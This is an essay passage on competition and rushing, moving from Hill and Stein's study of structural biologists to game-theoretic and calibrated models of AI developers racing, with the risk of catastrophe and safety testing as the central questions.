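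Another possible explanation is that important proteins are harder to solve. Larger proteins are generally harder, and adjusting for size tripled the share of the variation in quality that the analysis could explain, but it reduced the estimated effect of potential by only about 10%. Size does not capture every difficulty, and Hill and Stein had a comparison group that was particularly useful for addressing the rest.

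Since the early 2000s, structural-genomics groups have tried to solve the structures of as wide a variety of proteins as possible, in the United States with money from the National Institutes of Health. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, while other scientists do so for more than four-fifths, and they care less about being first. The quality of their structures fell much less as the proteins' potential rose. From the 10th to the 90th percentile of potential, the drop in quality was about 0.4 standard deviations larger among the other scientists. If important proteins were simply harder to solve, quality should have fallen just as steeply in the structural-genomics groups. These groups also spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while the other scientists spent less time on them. At low potential, where scientists had little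 reason to race, the two had similar quality.

This is strong evidence because it could easily have gone against the model. But it assumes that difficulty rises with potential equally in both groups, which would be wrong if the structural-genomics groups more often gave up on difficult proteins. The quality of their structures also fell with potential, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Hill and Stein suggest that these groups may compete a little, or that important proteins may be somewhat harder.

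Editors may also accept a rougher structure when the protein is important, which would let scientists stop sooner even if they feared no competitor. The comparison doesn't rule this out, because it would affect scientists who publish most of their work far more than groups that publish little of it. Hill and Stein found the same relationship between potential and quality among papers in the same journal, but a journal that accepts lower quality for more important proteins would also produce that relationship.

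### Asking scientists what they would do

A survey experiment helps with this because Hill and Stein randomly chose which scientists would read about a rival. They wrote to just over 3,000 structural biologists and received 309 complete responses. Some read about a project they could expect to publish in a top journal, and others read about one for a mid-ranking journal. The first group estimated a 72% chance that another team was competing, and the second group estimated 57%.

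In a separate question, some scientists read that a rival was very unlikely (less than a 10% chance) and others that one was very likely (more than 90%). Those with an unlikely rival said they would take 17 months to finish, and those with a likely rival said 11. The scientists with a likely rival also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments or reviewing their code. Their score for six kinds of check was 3.4% lower. The difference was between 5% and 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones.

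Random assignment removes differences between the scientists and between their real projects. It doesn't entirely remove the explanation about editors, because someone who hears that a rival is likely may imagine a more important project. The survey also asked about intentions, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks. If so, the true effect on quality is larger than the survey found.

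Hill and Stein also surveyed other fields, from ecology to social psychology, and received 8,237 complete answers in all. Scientists in every field said they would finish sooner if a rival was likely, and those in nearly every field planned fewer checks. Structural biologists stood out mainly in how strongly they expected a promising project to attract rivals.

### The missing direct link

The most direct test of the model gives the weakest evidence for it. If competition lowers quality, structures that were in a race should be worse than structures that were not. Scientists spent about five months less on the structures that were in a race, but the difference in quality was only 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

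Hill and Stein reply that a scientist's fear of a rival is what matters, whether or not there was one. Many who hurried had no competitor, and others had one they never suspected, so observed races are a poor measure of the threat. This may well be right, but any excuse for a failed prediction needs a separate check.

One estimate of the effect of competition used human proteins, which attract more competition because of their medical uses. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. If competition is the only reason their structures differ in quality from those of other proteins, this increase shortened the work by about two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. Human proteins were, if anything, slightly less complex than the rest, so complexity probably doesn't explain the lower quality. But if editors tolerate rougher structures of medically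 important proteins, the estimate is too large. The case for the model therefore rests mainly on the structural-genomics comparison and the survey.

The rushing may have harmed science, but later teams often solved the same proteins again, and their work closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The higher figure assumes that every repeated structure was a repair of rushed work, so the range is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

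### What second place is worth

Hill and Stein's model assumes only that the winner of a scientific race is rewarded more than the loser. This is weaker than the assumption economists had often made, that the winner takes all the credit. Hill and Stein tested their assumption in the published version of *Scooped!* (2025) by identifying 1,611 races in the Protein Data Bank and comparing what happened to the winners and losers.

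Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning papers and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They still received 44% of each pair's combined citations, whereas in a winner-take-all race they would have received none. Winners were slightly more likely to come from leading universities, so some of the gap could reflect reputation. But adjusting for such differences barely changed the estimates in the 2023 version.

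The scientists thought that losing was much worse. In a survey, 822 structural biologists expected a scooped paper to get 59% fewer citations than its rival. In the model, this mistake would cause a good deal of rushing. In the illustration above, with a 90% chance of a rival, scientists work for about 1.8 years and achieve 83% of the project's potential if the reward for second place is 21% smaller than for first. If they believe it is 59% smaller, they stop after 1.2 years, at 68%. Under winner-take-all, they would stop after about nine months, at 52%.

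So to predict how people will behave in a race, researchers need to know both the size of the prize and what the competitors believe about it. This also applies to AI companies, whose executives may be wrong about how much they would lose from a late release.

### The four conditions and AI developers

Hill and Stein expect their results to carry over to another field only if competitors agree on which projects are promising, lose something by coming second, and improve quality through steady work rather than lucky breakthroughs. All three conditions are plausible for AI companies deciding how long to test a new model. Finding out whether these companies test less when a rival is close would require the same kinds of data that Hill and Stein used.

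The natural unit for comparison is the release of a new flagship model. Release dates are public, but the models differ in size, price and purpose far more than two structures of the same protein do, and companies keep changing them after release. There are also few flagship releases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 standard deviations between two groups of projects, a researcher needs about 32 projects in each group. To detect the difference of 0.4 that remained after the structural-genomics comparison, she needs nearly 100 in each. And since most flagship models come from a handful of companies, each release adds less information than an independent project would.

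Structural biologists compete over one protein at a time, so some projects are contested and others aren't. The largest AI companies are easy to identify as competitors, but they compete over almost everything at once, so it is hard to find an uncontested project. A researcher could instead look at changes over time, such as how long a company tests before and after a rival's release. She would need to know when testing began, which companies sometimes reveal. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. But voluntary disclosures are a poor substitute for a repository that records nearly every finished project, including those that lost the race. Outsiders usually learn of an abandoned AI model only if the company or a journalist reveals it.

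Hill and Stein's model would also need to change, because its scientists can't see each other's progress, while AI companies watch each other's releases and know roughly who is ahead. AI race models differ on how companies respond to that knowledge.

Forecasts of a model's revenue or use, made before work on it begins, could provide a score for its potential. Companies presumably make such forecasts but have little reason to publish them. Investors' forecasts are easier to get, but they usually cover a whole company. Hill and Stein could estimate potential from thousands of earlier papers and their citations, but there aren't thousands of frontier models to learn from. A revenue forecast also tends to include a guess about what competitors will do, so it would mix potential with competition, which the test has to keep separate.

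Quality of execution is probably the hardest to measure. The test needs a measure of care, such as how thoroughly a company looked for dangerous behaviour and how much of it remained at release, rather than capability scores, because capability is what the companies are racing for. Many developers publish safety reports with their models, but they choose most of the tests themselves and change them from one model to the next. Government institutes and independent evaluators also test some models. To match the Protein Data Bank, an outside body would have to run the same checks on every model, including old ones. It could do this for models whose weights anyone can download, but it would need the company's help to test any other model that has been withdrawn.

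The test also needs developers who do similar work without caring much about being first. These could be publicly funded projects, such as the one in which Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released an open model called Apertus in 2025. The structural-genomics comparison worked because both groups had solved many proteins of similar potential, whereas public projects build much smaller systems than the frontier companies do. A difference in testing might therefore only reflect a difference in the systems. Comparing products within one company, some with close rivals and some without, would avoid this problem, much as Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist.

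The survey experiment would be the easiest part to copy. A researcher could ask employees who run safety tests how long they would spend on a new model and which checks they would complete. The question would randomly vary in whether it described a rival as about to release a similar model. The experiment would need only a few hundred willing respondents, though employees may be even more reluctant than scientists to say that they would cut a test short.

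## AI race models that predict opposite things

In Hill and Stein's model of scientific competition, researchers always rush more when they are more likely to have a rival. Among models of AI developers, some predict that an additional developer makes a disaster more likely, and others predict that it makes one less likely. The models also differ on whether it is safer for developers to know how far along their rivals are. These predictions conflict because the models make different assumptions, and readers can usually identify which assumption is responsible.

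### How much safety a lead buys

Each team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. As in the two-developer game, a team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity.

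Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the second-best team by D. If the leader wins at a safety level of s, the second team can expect a payoff of (1 − e)s. To win instead, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just below s − D, which would give it an expected payoff of almost s − D. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

$$s - D > (1-e)s, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad s > \frac{D}{e}.$$

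So the leader chooses a safety level of D/e, because any more caution would let the second team overtake it. If D/e is more than 1, the leader chooses total safety.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 0.4. The second team can expect a payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win and no more than 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 if it undercuts the leader on safety, so it gains nothing by undercutting. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 0.7. The second team loses in both cases, but its presence determines how dangerous the race is.

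Armstrong and colleagues give the same expression, D/e, and then average the risk over all possible leads. They assume that each capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. The best of n teams is then ahead by μ/(n + 1) on average. If μ is no larger than e, the average risk should therefore be $1 - \mu/(e(n+1))$, which matches their formula. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together.

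Adding teams also raises the risk when nobody knows any team's capability. But when each team knows only its own, adding teams can lower the risk. Weak teams then take risks and strong ones don't, so a disaster requires a weak team to win, which becomes less likely as more teams enter. If skill matters enough, this outweighs the extra competition. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, for example, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

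The model's best-known result is that information can be dangerous. The table gives the risk for two teams, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Teams could be this ignorant, because a team may know its own staff and budget without knowing how hard AI is to build. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were roughly in that position. If teams do know their own capabilities, the model supports no general rule about whether they should publish them. Publishing raises the risk in the first row, where skill and enmity both matter a great deal, and lowers it in the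 second.

### When the better team can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let luck affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. An early draft of the article, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the chance of winning with a lead of g in score as $1/(1+\exp(-mg))$, where m is the decisiveness of the race. As m increases, the race becomes more like the one Armstrong and colleagues model, in which any lead guarantees victory. When m is 5, a team that scores 0.3 more than its rival wins 82% of the time.

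The next table compares the two kinds of race for two teams that know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 1. The last column comes from solving the draft's equations.

| Lead in capability | Risk if the highest score always wins | Risk if m is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 55% |
| 1 | 0% | 17% |

Luck makes a close race safer, because cutting corners does less to improve a team's chances. But luck makes a lopsided race more dangerous, because the weaker team takes more risks and now sometimes wins.

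Publishing capabilities therefore makes teams compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut more corners if they discover they are close. Discovering that they are close does less harm when the race is less decisive. In the draft's simulations, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only if m is above about 6. Secrecy may not help much at those settings even in a perfectly decisive race, for which the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

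The reversal thus depends on how reliably the team with the best score wins, and a researcher could look for evidence on that. The draft suggests that the best-scoring team wins an AI race more reliably if progress comes from running known methods on more computing power, and less reliably if nobody knows which methods will work. A researcher could start by checking how often the developer with the most computing power has released the most capable system, although a developer's other strengths would complicate the comparison.

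### Two competitors or ten

The models disagree more sharply about the effect of the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how tightly to restrain a new technology. A player with looser restraints is more likely to win a prize, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, all the players suffer a catastrophe. The least restrained player therefore sets the risk for everyone. A more careful player gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the players end up equally reckless, at a level determined by the player who most wants to win.

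Losing is worth 0 to a player, winning is worth π and a catastrophe is worth −1. A player with a π of 1 would be indifferent between leaving things as they are and tossing a coin for either victory or catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that bet, so he concentrates on values below 1. In his worked example the risk rises in proportion to the looseness of the restraints, and the chance of catastrophe for N players in the safest equilibrium is

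$$\frac{(N-1)\alpha\pi}{(N-1)\alpha\pi + N(N+\pi)},$$

where α measures how strongly the contest favours the least restrained player. The table below uses one of his cases, with π at 0.1 and α at 30. A player whose restraints are 10% looser than its only rival's then wins about 95% of the time. The last column changes one assumption. It keeps Polborn's payoffs and his contest but lets only the winner's technology cause a catastrophe, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

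| Players | Risk if any player can cause the catastrophe | Risk if only the winner can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 42% | 58% |
| 5 | 32% | 69% |
| 10 | 21% | 71% |

In both columns, the danger appears when a second competitor enters, but adding more competitors then moves the columns in opposite directions. When only the winner can cause a catastrophe, a player who cuts corners adds to the danger only by winning. Each of ten equal players wins a tenth of the time, so each has little reason to hold back. When any player can cause a catastrophe, a player who cuts corners adds to the danger even by losing. A small advantage also helps less against more rivals, so players have less reason to cut corners.

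Models that fit the words "any player" can still make different assumptions. In the 2022 draft by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the losers' carelessness can also contribute to a disaster, but this makes the race more dangerous, whereas in the table it makes the race safer. The draft uses a weighted average of the teams' safety levels, so each team can leave part of the work to the others. Polborn counts only the lowest level, so the least safe team can't rely on the others to make up for it.

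Polborn's result applies to the safest equilibrium. Having no restraints is also an equilibrium for any number of players, because nobody gains by being the only careful one. More players therefore make it possible for everyone to be more careful, but don't guarantee it.

Polborn also co-wrote a model with the opposite result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts them towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

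In Polborn's earlier model, the only downside of restraint is a lower chance of winning. In the later one, each firm divides a budget between safety and speed, and the result comes from how competition affects that division. Adding a competitor also shrinks each firm's budget in the later model, because the firms split a fixed pool. This can't happen in the earlier model, where the players have no budgets.

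### When racing is a bad bet

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI if the market is below a critical size. In a larger market, the firm races even though it can expect to lose.

Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 1, and otherwise the winner gains 1 and the others gain nothing. With n equal firms, each firm's expected payoff is 0.8/n − 0.2, which is 0.2 for two firms, zero for four and −0.04 for five. Five firms would all be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one of them dropped out while the others carried on, it would still face the 20% risk with no chance of winning, so its expected payoff would fall to −0.2. As Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

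The critical size also determines how giving every firm more resources affects the risk of catastrophe. AGI always arrives sooner, but extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the resources on safety, and make it more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with few developers and reduce it in a crowded one. To use this result, a government would need to know whether the industry is above or below the critical size, which depends on what firms expect from AGI, and outsiders can't easily observe those expectations.

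### Too early and too late

Even with exactly two developers, competition can either speed up or delay release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system immediately or test it for one period first. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Testing catches only some unsafe systems. Because developers use similar methods, a failure at one firm is evidence that the other's system is unsafe.

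Suppose the two systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and there is a 60% chance that they are unsafe. A safe system brings in 1 per period from the whole market, and an unsafe one costs 1, which the firms share if they release together. If only one firm releases immediately and its system is safe, it keeps the larger share of the market when the other follows. The table shows a firm's expected payoff in two versions of the model.

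| | First firm keeps 90% of the market, tests catch 90% of unsafe systems | First firm keeps 60%, tests catch 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both test first | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| It releases now, its rival tests | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| It tests, its rival releases now | 0.04 | 0.16 |

In the version with a large first-mover advantage, each firm does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both release now and each gets 0.10, although each would get 0.14 if both tested first. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. In the other version, each firm does better by waiting, because it can learn from the result at no risk if its rival releases first. Both wait and each gets 0.07, although each would get 0.10 if both released now.

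The two assumptions that matter most are a large first-mover advantage, which makes firms hurry, and the chance to learn from a rival's mistakes, which makes them wait. Greater similarity between the systems tends to worsen whichever problem the firms already have, haste or delay. It makes a rival's release more informative, but it also raises the chance that both systems will turn out safe and compete for the same customers, which is when going first is profitable.

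The firms in this example wait too long only when judged by their combined profits. Society may still prefer that both wait if an unsafe system would do great harm to the public. So the "excessive delay" in this model doesn't imply that AI companies should test less.

### Whether a worse catastrophe slows the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that developers do not slow down when the possible catastrophe is worse. Every player suffers the catastrophe, whoever causes it, so the same loss appears in all their payoffs and cancels out when a player decides when to deploy.

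*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online post, reaches a different conclusion with a game in which two countries choose whether to build a superhuman AI. Winning is worth W, losing is worth −W and a catastrophe is worth −D. There is a probability q that whoever builds the AI loses control of it. If the rival builds, the risk of catastrophe is the same whether or not a country joins in, so the loss cancels and building is better. If the rival holds back, building brings $(1-q)W - qD$ and holding back brings 0. Building is then better only if

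$$q < \frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Above it, the game has a second equilibrium in which neither country builds. A worse catastrophe makes that equilibrium possible at a lower risk.

The loss cancels only when someone else will build the AI anyway. The post's conclusion depends on the possibility that nobody will, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also allows for. Researchers could look for evidence by asking developers what they expect their rivals to do if they stop, though developers may have reasons to exaggerate their rivals' determination.

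### Which way each model points

The table collects the main reversals. "Danger" covers the chance of disaster, the readiness to race and early release.

| Change | More danger | Less danger | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors beyond the second | Armstrong and colleagues, in most cases; Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Polborn, in the safest equilibrium | Whose carelessness counts, and whether safety and speed share a budget |
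| Private capabilities become public | Armstrong and colleagues, if skill and enmity matter enough; Emery-Xu and colleagues, in decisive races | Emery-Xu and colleagues, if luck matters enough | How reliably the best score wins |
| More resources for every firm | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, with many firms | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, with few firms | Whether a firm expects to gain from AGI |
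| Two firms compete instead of coordinating | Choi and colleagues, if going first pays well | Choi and colleagues, if tests are poor and firms can learn from a rival | The first-mover advantage and what a rival's release reveals |
| A worse catastrophe | None of these models | *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*; no effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Whether mutual restraint would prevent it |

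### Tools for thinking or rival theories

This table can be read as evidence that the models are conceptual, because together they exclude almost nothing. If a large developer left the market, the model by Armstrong and colleagues would fit if the others became more careful, and Polborn's would fit if they became less careful. A theorist could explain either outcome afterwards by choosing the model that fit it, just as turnout theorists could explain any level of voting by adding a sense of duty.

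The modellers don't seem to regard one another as opponents either. The 2022 draft treats the model by Armstrong and colleagues as a special case of its own model. Polborn made two opposite predictions about extra competitors without contradicting himself, because each holds under its own assumptions. RAND, a research organisation, describes its model of the race to AGI as "mathematically neutral" and offers it to policymakers as a way to compare strategies. On this reading, the models have already succeeded by showing that "more competition is dangerous" is incomplete until someone specifies whose mistakes can cause the disaster.

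But opposite predictions also make it possible to test rival models against each other. When one model predicts that care will increase and another that it will decrease, even a crude measure of care can distinguish them. Each model rules out some outcomes, although the collection as a whole rules out none.

The second argument is right about what is possible, but only if a researcher decides which model's assumptions fit the case before seeing the result. Otherwise, anyone whose preferred model made the wrong prediction can say that its assumptions didn't fit the case. Armstrong and colleagues and Polborn derive predictions without testing them, so their models are conceptual for now. To test them, a researcher would first have to establish which of the assumptions in the last column of the table hold.

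### A test with opposite predictions

The reversal about the number of competitors is the easiest to test, because an experimenter can control both that number and whose carelessness can cause a catastrophe. Volunteers would play in groups of two or five. Each would choose a level of risk from 0% to 90%, and a computer would pick a winner using Polborn's contest with α set to 30. The winner would gain one dollar, and in a catastrophe every member of the group would lose ten dollars from an initial payment, so π would be 0.1.

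The chance of catastrophe would be the highest risk anyone chose in half of the groups, and the risk the winner chose in the other half. For the first half, Polborn's formula predicts that the risk will fall from 42% with two players to 32% with five. For the second half, the version in which only the winner's choice counts predicts that it will rise from 58% to 69%.

| Effect of going from two players to five | What it would favour |
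|---|---|
| Less risk when the highest choice counts, more when the winner's does | Both mechanisms, each under its own rule |
| More risk under both rules | The view that extra competitors are generally dangerous, against Polborn |
| Less risk under both rules | The view that extra competitors encourage care, against Armstrong and colleagues |
| No difference under either rule | Neither model, if the experiment is large enough |

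The last row matters because small experiments often find no difference. If the groups' levels of risk had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the experimenter would need about 100 groups of each size under each rule, or 1,400 volunteers in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 10 points.

When the highest choice counts, many levels of risk are equilibria, including the maximum. Five reckless players would therefore not refute Polborn, who predicts only that a safer outcome is available to them. Non-binding discussion beforehand should help each group settle on the safest level that nobody wants to exceed. The experimenter would have to state this auxiliary assumption in advance because it could fail. For example, five people may find it harder to agree than two.

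Such an experiment could show that people respond to the number of competitors as one of the models predicts, but it couldn't show which rule AI developers face. Another application Polborn suggests, to criminal gangs, helps with this. Gangs gain from violence, but if any gang goes too far, the government may crack down on all of them. AI developers would be in a similar position if one company's accident led regulators to suspend every company's systems. If regulators punished only the company responsible, the rule in which the winner's carelessness counts might be a closer match.

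A merger between developers would provide evidence from the real market. Suppose two of five similar developers merge and keep their combined staff and computing power, in a country where one serious accident would stop all the developers' work. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that the industry will devote a larger share of its resources to safety, because the same pool is divided among fewer firms. Polborn's model predicts looser restraints in the safest equilibrium, because there are four players instead of five. An outside evaluator could run the same checks before and after the merger. Safer new systems would favour the shared-budget model, and less safe ones would favour Polborn's. The arrival of a fifth developer would be a poorer test of the shared-budget model, because newcomers usually bring their own money and so change the industry's total resources.

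## A race model with calibrated numbers

The race models in the last section predict whether risk will rise or fall, but not how long a real race would last. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives numbers for both risk and duration in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan's baseline assumes that three competing AI companies get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Calibrated to those assumptions, the model predicts that a common rule setting the pace for all three in their joint interest would lengthen this stretch to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

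### The parts of the model

The dangerous stretch, which Gan calls the takeoff period, begins with the first AI that fully automates coding and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on research that makes AI more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

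Progress depends on how much computing power goes into research and on how capable the AI already is, because better AI helps to build its successor. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace. Each company's total computing power doubles every six months regardless of how the company uses it, so a company that progresses more slowly has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage. Halving the share used for research from 50% to 25% therefore delays the end of the race by only about four months.

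The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet:

$$\text{hazard} = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

F is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period, and $\dot{F}$ is the speed at which it rises. h is the danger of having an AI of that capability in use, and this danger accumulates month by month. k is the danger of each step to a stronger AI. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the usual 5% cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would otherwise be. Delay therefore adds months of exposure but also allows more safety knowledge to build up before the worst stages. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$, so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

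A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, each company keeps a base value, and one also wins a prize, commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against a rival by $e^{\kappa}$, where κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. At the baseline κ of 0.075, a company a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three were level.

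### Where the inputs come from

| Origin | Inputs |
|---|---|
| The AI Futures Project's example | 18 months at full speed; 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed; 40% under a system of risk limits; three companies |
| Gan's assumptions | 50% of computing power in capability research and 5% in safety; computing power doubles every six months; quadrupling it doubles the pace; research is ten times as fast at the end; half the hazard comes from having AI in use; three-quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability range; half of safety learning needs no computing power of its own; the prize is half of the industry's value; companies discount the future by 3% a year |
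| Fitted values | The overall speed of research (to give 18 months); the scale of the hazard (to give 75%); the productivity of safety research (to give 40%); κ (to give a 50% research share) |

The judgments in the first row come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating AI companies. They are numbers that imaginary risk assessors might give. The group offers them "for the sake of example" and calls itself "highly uncertain" about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

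Gan also had to interpret the 40%, which in the example is the risk that remains if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan represents this as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues and computing power stops growing. But the AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down matters most late in the takeoff period. It also expects a cap to encourage other precautions, such as safer but less efficient designs. If some of the fall from 75% to 40% comes from better timing or from those precautions, the model overstates what a month of safety research achieves. If safety research were three-quarters as productive as the fitted value, racing companies would put the maximum of 95% into capability research, and the risk would be 89%. This question remains open because, as Gan notes in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development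 Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard.

The 69 months depend heavily on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months. Under the common rule, a company puts only 0.06% of its computing power into capability research. After 69 months it has about 2,900 times as much computing power as it started with, so 0.06% of it is more than three times what a company at full speed used for research at the beginning. If computing power never grew, the 69 months would become roughly 75 years.

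The 69-month figure also depends on no foreign rival catching up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If the common rule may delay the end by at most a year, its best result is 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

### How the contest gets its size

The central quantity in the model is the value of a month, which is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces H. When every company puts 50% into research, this value is 0.083, or 8.3% in Gan's units. If all three companies delayed by a month, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

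Under the common rule, the companies keep slowing down until another month saves no more than the 0.25% they lose to discounting. A company that slows down alone removes only its own third of the hazard, or 2.75%, and takes the full loss from the delay. For 50% to be an equilibrium, that loss must also be 2.75%. Since discounting accounts for 0.25%, the other 2.5% must come from the company's lower chance of winning the prize.

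Gan multiplies everything by three to state it for the whole industry. With N companies, a monthly discount rate of r and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, the condition is

$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where V is the value of a month. With the baseline numbers, this is 8.25% = 0.75% + κ × 2 × 0.5, so κ must be 7.5%, or 0.075.

The calculation therefore obtains the contest's contribution by subtracting discounting and the shared hazard from a total determined by the assumed speed. Gan acknowledges that the calibration target largely sets the contest's share of this total. If companies hurry because their investors are impatient, or because each believes it is more careful than its rivals, the calculation will attribute that haste to the contest too. The sense-of-duty term in the turnout equation has the same defect. The fit also can't distinguish a large prize that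 depends weakly on timing from a small one that depends strongly on timing, because the fit determines only the product of κ and π.

Gan's best-known figure, 91%, has the same origin. The risk is 75% under racing and 6% under the common rule, a gap of 69 percentage points. Without the contest, the companies would put 0.33% into research and the risk would be 12%, so removing the contest closes 63 of those points, or 91%. But the 75% is an input, and the 12% and the 6% come from versions of the model in which a head start earns nothing. If the missing motive were something other than the contest, removing it would close the same 91%.

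### How far the results move

The 91% also depends on removing the contest first. This lowers the value of a month at which companies stop slowing down from 8.25% to 0.75%, a drop of 7.5 points. If each company instead has to count all the hazard it causes first, the threshold falls to 2.75%, and removing the contest afterwards lowers it by only another 2.5 points. The two forces multiply each other, so whichever is removed first accounts for most of the drop. Neither order is more correct in the model, so Gan also reports the average.

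The assumed chance of catastrophe matters as much. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance, a figure from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and refits the model.

| | 75% chance at full speed | 25% chance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a month when companies race | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Research share without the contest | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Chance of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
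| Gap closed by the contest, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Gap closed by the contest, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

On average, then, the contest is the larger cause of the gap at 75% and the smaller one at 25%. Other changes matter less. The first-removal figure stays between 90% and 92% if racing companies put 25% or 75% into research instead of 50%. This stability offers only limited reassurance, because the calculation would attribute most of the gap to the contest for any race much faster than the other two forces can explain.

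The model can't be fitted if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the shared hazard then push companies past 50% research even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report median estimates of 5% to 10%. The surveys don't cover a full-speed takeoff, for which the risk should be higher, but they suggest a simple rival explanation, which is that companies may race because their leaders think the danger is small.

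The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month of extra exposure adds more danger. At 12 months or less, a company whose rivals put 50% into research would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible. This limit is awkward because the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the period range from 9 to 18 months. The fit also fails if the system of risk limits leaves a risk above about 49% instead of 40%, or if more than about 79% of the hazard comes from AI in use.

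### What the calibration is good for

Gan calls the numbers a scenario and writes that "they are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of catastrophe risk". They can still be used to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent. Suppose someone believes that unrestrained development carries a 75% risk, that the companies know this, and that discounting is their only reason to hurry. By Gan's calculation, that person should expect the companies to put about 0.33% of their computing power into capability research. Anyone who expects a share near 50% has to give up one of those beliefs. The calculation doesn't show which one, but it makes a vague argument about why companies race into a more specific one about what their leaders want and how dangerous they think AI is.

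The exact figures are a poor guide to policy, because small changes in uncertain inputs have large effects. Two companies would put 11% into research, three would put in 50%, and four 95%. Halving κ lowers the figure for three companies from 50% to 8%, with a 49% risk.

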